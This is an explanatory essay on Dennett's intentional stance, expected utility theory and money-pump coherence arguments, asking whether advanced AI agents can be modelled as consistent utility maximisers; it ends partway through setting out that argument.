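# The intentional stance and whether advanced AI agents can be modelled as consistent utility maximisers

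## The question, and what preferences and utility functions are

A person playing chess against a computer can predict that the program will defend its queen, without having seen its code, by asking what a competent player who wanted to win would do in that position. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. Someone using it treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act on them. The method works on people, animals and machines, and does not require knowing what goes on inside them.

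Dennett (1971) used chess computers as an example in *Intentional Systems*. He observed that the best programs of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent did better to work out the most rational move and expect the program to play it.

Forecasts about advanced AI often make a stronger assumption, that the system has one stable utility function, meaning a fixed scoring of outcomes that all of its choices serve. The chess opponent needs only a rough idea of the program's goals that holds for the next few moves. But someone forecasting how an AI agent will act in a situation that nobody has yet observed needs the agent's goals to be the same there as in familiar situations. The agent's choices must also fit together well enough that a goal inferred from some of them applies to the rest. Researchers disagree about whether advanced agents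 will be like this. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part arises because people use "has a utility function" for several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should be consistent with one another. It starts from a preference relation, which records whether the agent ranks one option at least as high as another, for each pair of options in a given set. If the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A, it is indifferent between them. If it ranks A at least as high as B but not the other way round, it strictly prefers A.

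Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Real agents can violate both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing an option in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone might have no ranking of these options, which differs from indifference because a tiny bonus added to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, but may leave a person with no ranking still unable to choose. A buyer can violate transitivity by comparing each pair of cars on whichever feature stands out, for example by preferring car A to car B for speed, B to C for safety, and C to A for looks.

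Whether an agent's preferences are complete can depend on what "prefers" means. Some economists use the word simply for what an agent chooses or would choose. Completeness then holds automatically, since an agent that must take one of two options will take one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers use the word for a judgement that lies behind the choice and explains it. On that reading, an agent can choose between two options without having ranked them. This is a practical problem with machines, because a language model told to answer "A" or "B" will usually do so, and finding out whether the answer reflects any ranking takes further work.

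A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, because those conditions let us rank the options from worst to best with no pair left uncompared and no cycles. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 100, 2 and 1.

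To measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another, decision theorists bring in risk. A lottery, in their sense, is any option that yields one of several outcomes with given probabilities. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option for which this number is highest.

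### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

It is not obvious why an agent should rank lotteries by this particular average. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern approached the matter from the other end. They looked only at an agent's preferences over lotteries and worked out which conditions would make it look like an expected utility maximiser. There are four:

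- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B above C, then some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as what it gets otherwise is the same in both cases.

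The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. If u works, so does au + b for any positive a and any b.

Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people would say they'd never risk death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has drawn a better-known objection from the economist Maurice Allais, who described pairs of lotteries over which many people violate it and see nothing irrational in doing so.

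The theorem lets us use an agent's known preferences to predict its choices between new options. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which only fixes the scale. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and since the agent is indifferent between the two, u(B) = 0.7. Suppose the agent must now choose between B for certain and a new lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The agent should take B, because the new lottery has an expected utility of only 0.6.

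The same answer follows from the conditions without any numbers for utility. The 70/30 and 60/40 lotteries share a 60% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. In the remaining 10%, the 70/30 lottery gives A and the 60/40 lottery gives C. The agent prefers A to C, so by independence it prefers the 70/30 lottery to the 60/40 lottery. It is indifferent between the 70/30 lottery and B, so by transitivity it prefers B to the 60/40 lottery.

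Changing the scale doesn't affect the ranking. With u(A) = 5 and u(C) = 1, B has a utility of 3.8 and the 60/40 lottery has an expected utility of 3.4. A single observed indifference also determines the agent's choice between B and every lottery over A and C. The agent will take the lottery if the chance of A is above 70%, and B if it is below. If the agent takes the 60/40 lottery over B, then it has broken one of the conditions, or its preferences have changed since the earlier question.

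In most real decisions, the agent isn't given probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in 1954 by proving that if an agent's preferences meet a longer list of conditions, they determine both a probability function and a utility function. The probabilities are usually interpreted as the agent's beliefs and the utilities as its desires, so Savage's agent is roughly the rational agent of the intentional stance, with "rational" defined by axioms.

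These results are conditional. By themselves, they give no reason to think that any particular agent meets the conditions, and they imply nothing about the agent's inner workings. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) writes only that preferences meeting the four conditions behave "as if" they maximised expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utilities as basic and derive from them what an agent ought to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences, so their u summarises the agent's preferences and need not cause them. The theorem also does not limit which outcomes the agent values. A, B and C could be holiday destinations or numbers of paperclips, and an agent that ranks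 sickness above health can meet all four conditions.

### Three meanings of "has a utility function"

Someone who attributes a utility function to a system may be making any of these claims:

- Representability: some utility function exists which the system's behaviour maximises.
- Predictive usefulness: a simple utility function fitted to some of the system's choices predicts other choices.
- Internal objective: the system contains a representation of what it seeks and uses it to choose actions.

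We learn very little about a system just from being able to describe it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does exactly what such an agent would do, but we learn nothing from the description, because whoever devised it already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match.

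Describing a thermostat as a utility maximiser helps predict what it will do, at least in an ordinary house. If utility is highest when the room is at 20°C and falls as the temperature moves away from that, one can predict that the thermostat will turn the boiler on when someone opens a window in winter and off again once the room has warmed up. An internal objective is harder to find. A generous observer could call the dial setting a representation of what the device seeks, but nothing inside the device ties that setting to warmth. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, as Dennett noted, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

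To show this, Levine proposes wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Whenever the temperature falls below 20°C, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. The utility function that worked well before now predicts the opposite of what happens. One can still write down a utility function that fits this behaviour by giving the highest score to closing the switch whenever the sensor reads below 20°C, but that function only restates the wiring.

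A conventional chess program comes much closer to having an internal objective. It contains a routine that scores positions, and it looks several moves ahead for the move that leads to the best score. But a useful description of its play need not match anything in that routine. Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to opponents, who could usually expect to chase the queen around the board, but no such goal appeared anywhere in the program.

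Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described several ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first, moving on to others only if it finds no acceptable move, and use a scoring system that rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Early on, few moves by the lesser pieces are aggressive enough, so the search keeps reaching the queen. Alternatively, the program may try clumsily to control the centre, and strong opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, Cummins wrote, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal. Either mechanism would justify the programmer's remark in games between strong players. But against a beginner who never threatens the knights, the program with clumsy centre play might well not bring its queen out early, while the one with lopsided scoring still would. The inner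 workings therefore matter most for predicting behaviour in conditions unlike those already observed.

Knowing a system's internal objective doesn't guarantee good predictions either. An amateur may know a strong chess engine's goal and still fail to guess its next move because, as Dennett conceded, the observer may be worse than the computer at finding the best one. Knowing the goal does narrow the options, since perhaps only half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are reasonable. The engine's choices also need not fit a single ranking. If it searches deeper when it has more time, it can choose different moves in the same position on different days, even with the same scoring routine.

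Inferring an internal objective from behaviour is also difficult because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. A drone with a correct map and the goal of causing a crash could fly the same route.

Research on AI goals divides along similar lines. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) distinguish behavioural work, in which researchers test how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does, from mechanistic work, in which they search for goals in its internal states. They doubt that either can deliver an objective measure. Whether or not they are right, predicting a system's behaviour successfully is evidence that attributing the goal is useful for prediction. Showing that the system has an internal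 objective requires further evidence, such as an intervention like the rewired thermostat or an examination of the system's internal states.

### How developers train language models

A programmer writes the scoring routine in a conventional chess program. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants and many AI agents, are instead produced by training. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it to predict text. For each passage, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the values so that the network would have given a higher probability to the token that actually followed. Repeating this over a huge body of writing produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that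 people rate highly, often to keep to a chosen personality and set of values, and to solve mathematics and coding tasks whose results a computer can check. Gains in capability come increasingly from this later training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific assessment of that name.

No one writes a utility function into the model at any stage. The scores used to train it belong to the training procedure. The score for predicting text depends on how well the model predicts the next token, not on the state of the world. The reward in later training does rate results, such as whether a program runs correctly, but it is used to change the network's weights, and the model can operate afterwards without it. Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its own goal, especially in conditions that differ from those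 of its training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models do have utilities of their own, but they too distinguish these from the reward models that developers use in training.

An internal objective could still arise without anyone having designed it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar point about beliefs, arguing that even if an algorithm only leads a system to minimise a measure of error, some of the system's internal states could come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. But no line of code would specify an objective that arose this way, so anyone who attributes a utility function to a language model has to infer it from the model's behaviour or from what researchers find inside it.

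## Dennett's account of predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Dennett introduced the intentional stance in 1971 as one of three ways to predict what a system will do. He spent the next twenty years explaining how to apply it, when it is informative, and what makes an attributed belief true. Researchers have since formalised the stance mathematically and applied it to language models. Dennett's version requires much less consistency from a system than expected utility theory does, which is easy to miss because both use the word "rational".

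### The three stances

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The method works for everything in principle, but for most complicated objects nobody could do the calculation.

Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what it was built or evolved to do. In Dennett's example, almost anyone can tell at a glance when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. The prediction holds only while the clock works properly. If someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to use physics to predict what it will do.

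The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system is well designed for its goals and so will act rationally. In practice, someone playing against a chess computer predicts its move by looking for the best one given the information it has, although they could in principle trace the currents through its circuits or step through its program line by line. Dennett remarked that his prediction might depend on whether the computer had information about his weakness for knight-bishop exchanges. The same person might, without contradiction, take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

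Each assumption makes prediction easier but adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also if every part works as intended but the program has a weakness that makes it choose a bad move.

### Attributing beliefs and desires

In Dennett's procedure, an observer first works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer works out which action would further those desires, given those beliefs.

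Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to treat the system as believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room can see everything needed to compare the number of people in glasses with the number in trousers, but will normally have no belief about it because the comparison doesn't bear on their interests. False beliefs need a special explanation, which Dennett thought would consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake.

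One first attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them. Attributing a bizarre or self-destructive desire requires a special explanation, as attributing a false belief does.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We attribute to it beliefs about both, along with desires to eat and to avoid danger, and predict that it will go right. As Dennett pointed out, we can make this prediction without knowing about maze experiments. But we have to assume that the mouse can combine "there is a cat on the left" with "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" and conclude that it had better not go left. If we attributed the beliefs without the ability to combine them, we couldn't rule out the mouse walking up to the cat,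 so we couldn't use those beliefs to predict what it would do.

The assumption of rationality also deals with a circularity in inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. A man standing under a tree suggests that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and we can infer that desire only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. A single action therefore can't establish both the belief and the desire. Dennett avoided this problem by assuming that, in general and over the long run, a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances. He thought natural selection made this a safe assumption for living things. On an unfamiliar planet, we could identify what helps and harms the inhabitants and provisionally attribute beliefs and desires to them.

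Dennett started by treating the system as an ideally rational agent that believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, then lowered that standard as circumstances required. The system only needs to reach the conclusions that bear on its current situation. When a prediction fails, Dennett expected us to look first for something the person didn't hear or know, or to change our estimate of how much they care about each goal, before doubting their rationality. As exceptions accumulate, predictions become harder to make, and eventually we do better to switch to the design stance.

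The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. It won't give us a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may let us predict with great confidence that the trader will stay out of utility shares today, or that the politician will break with the party to support the unions. Dennett counted this as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details can support further predictions. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid KGB agent, we could predict a chain of events that no practical extension of physics would let us predict: the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, journalists would write about it, and readers would send letters to the editors.

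### What the Martian physicists miss

The lectern that "wants" to stay where it is doesn't count as an intentional system, because attributing the desire to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. One objection to this test is that it seems to make whether a thermostat has beliefs depend on who is looking at it, since an engineer can understand a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the objection to people. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle, and so wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us.

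Dennett replied that the Martians could still overlook a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Indefinitely many other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. The regularity is what all these movements have in common, and the Martians could predict the ones the broker actually made without seeing it.

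He then imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, and the human hears from her side of the call that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying the bottle. The Martian can predict the same thing only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the way. The human's success without any of that information would look like magic.

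Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact test of when a pattern exists. He printed frames of 900 black or white dots, each frame showing five black bars with some random noise added. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. The frame contains a pattern if it can be described in fewer bits, for example as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". The saving shrinks as the noise grows. By a standard formula from information theory, specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 if one in four is wrong. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions take 900 bits and no pattern remains.

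Dennett's other illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one could play chess. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. But an observer who recognises the chess player can predict it by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The intentional stance is therefore useful even to someone who could predict the system perfectly without it, because it gives a much shorter description, though with some errors. The lectern fails this test too, since "it stays put" is shorter than any account of its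 beliefs.

Dennett called his position "mild realism". He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody expects to find by cutting an object open but which are useful for describing real forces. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, while Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something much better. Dennett thought a pattern was real if it allowed successful predictions, whatever produced it. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) conceded that the label "mild realism" had been a tactical mistake, but he stood by the view. Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how much realism the view involves, and proposed that a system fits a pattern well only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations in which the pattern comes from a contrived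 translation rather than from the system.

### How a thermostat's beliefs become definite

The mechanism in a thermostat could just as well control a water tank, so we have little reason to say that its "belief" is about warmth. Dennett asked what would happen if we kept improving the thermostat. We might give it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

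Each addition to the thermostat requires more internal structure and makes it harder to use for anything else. Nobody could wire the improved version to a train to regulate its speed. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is practical, and Dennett was then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He saw no single point at which this happens, and treated the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule that would exclude simple thermostats. He would allow talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

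Dennett's thermostat argument gives a system's inner workings a larger role than he gave them in 1971. He held then that successful intentional predictions could not confirm any particular account of a system's design. Ten years later he argued that predictive success over a wide range of behaviour severely constrains what the system's inner workings can be. The two claims are compatible. For example, a household robot that copes with every room and every request must have a rich internal organisation, but many different organisations might produce that behaviour.

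### Rival interpretations of the same person

Two people could also interpret the same system differently and predict it equally well. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each usually predicts her behaviour correctly and treats his errors as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, such as when they predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If their records stay about equal, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his interpretation, Dennett held that no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

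This argument concerns what is possible, and Dennett gave no real example. In 1981 he had called radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings, because a larger body of behaviour leaves less room for a second interpretation, just as a longer coded message leaves less room for a second decoding. Ella's case still illustrates a serious problem for forecasters. Two attributions can have equally good records but disagree about the event that matters most, and forecasters then can't use the records to choose between them.

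### What the account requires of a system

Dennett's account doesn't require a system to have one stable utility function. He came closest to requiring one in 1971, when he defined rationality as "optimal design relative to a goal or optimally weighted hierarchy of goals". In chess, the goals would include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and one could express their weights as a function that scores positions. But the observer may adjust the weights whenever a prediction fails, and they needn't stay the same from one situation to the next. Dennett also didn't require preferences to be complete or to satisfy the independence condition on lotteries. He regarded economics and game theory as intentional theories, which succeed to the extent that people approximate the ideal agents in them. Expected utility theory is in this sense related to the intentional stance but stricter, because it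 uses precise axioms in place of a rough idea of what it would be sensible to do.

Dennett's remarks on language give another reason not to assume a fixed ranking. He imagined a diner who asks for baked beans, wanting no particular number of them, and hears the reply "Yes sir. How many?" Less absurd requests for detail can also push people into stating desires more specific than any they had, and once people have stated those desires, they acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. If the question helps to create the preference, the answer is poor evidence of a ranking that existed beforehand.

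So one can successfully predict an agent from the intentional stance while its goals shift between situations and leave many options unranked.

### Stich on human irrationality

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argued that an account built on ideal rationality can't describe the mistakes people often make. For example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. A man who is allergic to chocolate buys a bar and eats it, knowing he faces a week of hives. We explain such behaviour by citing beliefs that people failed to put together and desires they ought not to have.

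Stich also disputed Dennett's claim about what we do when a prediction fails. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, we first assume that he isn't yet good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat. In another example, a safety engineer named Oscar had data that implied an equation any competent colleague would have recognised as a sign of danger. Nobody could have known about this implication at the time, because the proof depended on a theorem that a mathematician found six months after the explosion. An agent that believed everything its beliefs implied would have stopped the operation, but it would be absurd to blame Oscar for not doing so.

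Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings and called them the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, we keep the ideal and switch to the design stance when someone falls short of it. Dennett defended something like this by comparing human error to illegal moves in chess. If a group of poor players overlooks three illegal moves in the average game, they are still playing ordinary chess, and we shouldn't invent a rule that permits three. This is a fair defence of keeping a standard, but it doesn't help us predict the boy at the lemonade stand, whom we readily understand as having beliefs, desires and poor arithmetic. Appealing to evolution doesn't support the hard line either because, as Stich pointed out, natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may hold many false beliefs that help it live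 longer.

On the soft line, the observer starts by assuming ideal rationality, then adjusts for what experience has shown about the limits of a particular person's or species' memory and reasoning. Dennett moved towards this view in later work, but insisted that such knowledge rests on a framework of rational norms. The soft line succeeds in defending the stance as a method of prediction. But accepting it means accepting that rationality alone often won't give the right answer, and that the observer has to learn which mistakes a system makes.

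Stich preferred to drop the ideal of rationality and say that we measure other people against ourselves. This explains why we understand familiar errors more easily than strange ones. But it helps less with a creature whose reasoning is very unlike ours. Dennett's approach at least offers a start there, since we can ask what would be sensible in the creature's position.

### Fodor and Lepore on whether attribution is normative

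Under Dennett's rule, we attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have, which makes attribution partly a matter of norms. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, denied that prediction needs any such rule. If people who believe "p" and "if p then q" went on to believe q only 87% of the time, attributing the first two beliefs would still be useful. Often we need no assumption about rationality, only a reliable link between one state and another, or between a state and an action. We can predict that the moon will look larger to our friends when it is near the horizon, that a certain chess player will fall for a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once), and that the newsboy will bring tomorrow's paper.

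Dennett replied that nobody could measure the 87% without assuming rationality. He imagined a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire on which people mark "p" and "if p then q" as true but mark q as false 13% of the time. Persistent errors of this kind would be the best possible evidence that they hadn't understood the sentences. Looking for the beliefs in the brain wouldn't help, because we would need the same assumption to translate whatever we found there. He classed the moon illusion and the weakness for knight forks as facts about how people are built, which belong to the design stance.

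The questionnaire argument refutes the idea that we could identify each belief separately and only afterwards check whether the beliefs fit together. We would have no grounds for attributing those beliefs to someone who got nearly all such inferences wrong. But the argument doesn't show that every prediction depends on rationality. A chess player who sets a trap with a knight is relying on the opponent's record and needs no theory of how the opponent searches for moves, even if we call the opponent's weakness a design fact. Approximate rationality across most of a system's behaviour therefore seems necessary for attributing beliefs to it, but many particular predictions rest on known habits, including irrational ones.

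### Systems that behave rightly for the wrong reasons

Dennett held that being a "true believer" consists in nothing more than being reliably predictable through the intentional stance. Two philosophers described machines meant to refute claims of this kind. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a computer that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and picks each reply by looking up what the other person has typed so far. It converses like an intelligent person, but only its programmers did any thinking. Two years later, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking body whose movements a computer on Mars controls by radio, using a list of what a typical person would do after any given history.

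Dennett's discussion of complexity suggests an answer to Block. Small increases in what a system can handle tend to multiply the internal complexity it needs, so a brain of limited size must use some compact and general method. Suppose the other party has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. A table covering twenty turns would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that converses well for an hour is therefore almost certainly not looking up whole conversations. This is a good reply about what fluent behaviour is evidence for, but it fails as a defence of the definition, because a merely conceivable machine is enough to show that a system could be predictable as if it had beliefs without having any.

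Peacocke's computer needs an equally impossible list, but live Martians could steer the body instead. Dennett granted that we would have to revise our views about believers if some "people" turned out to be puppets under Martian control. Stich used this concession against him, since the puppets would remain as predictable as before and so, by Dennett's definition, would still be believers. One could reasonably answer that the Martians and the body form a single intentional system. But to know where that system begins and ends, an observer has to find out how the body works, which its behaviour alone wouldn't reveal.

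The hidden mechanism can matter for prediction as well as for the definition of belief. Block's machine cannot reply once the conversation goes beyond the entries in its table, and the Martians might tire of acting like a typical person. An observer who had seen only the earlier behaviour would have no reason to expect either change.

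## The case that capable agents will act like expected utility maximisers

Some researchers expect advanced AI agents to come close to having fully consistent preferences, though Dennett's method doesn't require this. They argue that inconsistent preferences make an agent lose out on things it wants, so whatever makes agents more capable will also tend to make them more consistent, until they act like expected utility maximisers.

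The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, an early proponent, predicted in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would be "driven to clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, set out the reasoning at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that if we can't view an agent as having consistent utilities, it must be giving up something it wants for nothing. Claims of this kind are called coherence arguments. Proponents usually support them by describing a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it began with.

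### Money pumps for cyclic preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay one unit of money for the swap. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then has A again and is three units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Reasonable-looking preferences can produce such a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic takes the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart and the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. A dean who charges $20 per swap can move him from full professor to assistant, then to associate, then back to full, leaving him in the same job and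 $60 poorer.

An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. If it held B, it would pay to swap it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave it with A and three units poorer, and it would rather keep C. So it makes only the first swap, and it hasn't been exploited, because it has paid one unit to replace A with C, which it prefers.

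The trader can get round this by changing the offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defended a pump that works on agents who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the agent again starts with A and knows that up to three offers are coming:

1. It can pay one unit to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, which ends the trading.
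3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus one unit. The agent prefers A minus one unit, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't refuse them. If the cycle persists when every option comes with a little extra money, the trader can lengthen the sequence until the agent pays more than a million dollars.

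Some philosophers reply that the agent could decide at the outset to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, which they call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to turn down C at the last offer while preferring it to what it has, which he considers irrational. If the agent instead changes its preferences so that it no longer wants C, it escapes the money pump because its preferences are no longer cyclic. These are good points about rationality, but they don't establish what a machine will do. An AI agent built to keep to its plans could have cyclic preferences and still end up with A.

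### A money pump for independence

An expected utility maximiser's preferences must satisfy independence as well as transitivity. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of Allais's lotteries to show how violating independence could cost an agent money. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, and many of them also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

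No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, the first preference requires

u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M)

and the second requires

0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets whatever the switch is set to, either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million, so before the toss the player has a 50% chance of $1 million. The player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin then lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. The player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move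 the switch back.

A player who looks ahead wouldn't pay the first penny, knowing that the switch would end up back where it was. But Gustafsson has a version of the pump that works on this player too. Applied to Yudkowsky's lotteries, it starts with the switch on the 90% chance of $5 million. The player can pay a penny to lock it there. If they don't and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to move it to the certain $1 million for free. The player knows that they would accept, so refusing to pay would leave them with a 50% chance of $1 million. They prefer the 45% chance of $5 million that they get by locking the switch, so they pay the penny. They could have had the same lottery for nothing by refusing both offers.

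This argument assumes that the agent predicts its own later choices correctly and that, at each point, it considers only what can still happen. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent must ignore its earlier plan and what it would have got on heads. An agent that evaluates whole plans and then carries them out can violate independence without losing the penny. The description of each outcome must also include everything the agent cares about. If someone would be miserable at winning nothing after turning down a certain million, that is a different outcome from merely winning nothing, and their choices may not violate independence.

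Even then, the pump rules out only preferring one option to another and reversing that preference when the same chance of something else is added to both. To get the full condition that expected utility theory uses, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and the principle that a lottery gets worse when one of its prizes does.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of death, however small, to get two candy bars instead of one. It would then pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk as to remove a one-in-ten risk. Gustafsson counts this as almost a money pump, because the agent pays a definite amount for nearly nothing. But the agent does get a small reduction in risk for its money, so it hasn't accepted a certain loss.

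### From avoidable losses to a utility function

With the pumps in place, we can write out the case for expecting capable agents to be expected utility maximisers:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the conditions of expected utility theory, some series of choices would leave it with an avoidable loss. (Mathematical, given assumptions about how the agent chooses over time.)
2. Capable agents will meet or anticipate such choices often enough for the losses to matter. (Empirical.)
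3. Training, competition or self-modification will remove the preferences that cause these losses. (Empirical.)
4. So capable agents' preferences will satisfy the conditions. (Follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. An agent whose preferences satisfy the conditions ranks its options by their expected utility under some utility function. (Mathematical: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.)
6. So capable agents will act like expected utility maximisers. (Follows from 4 and 5.)

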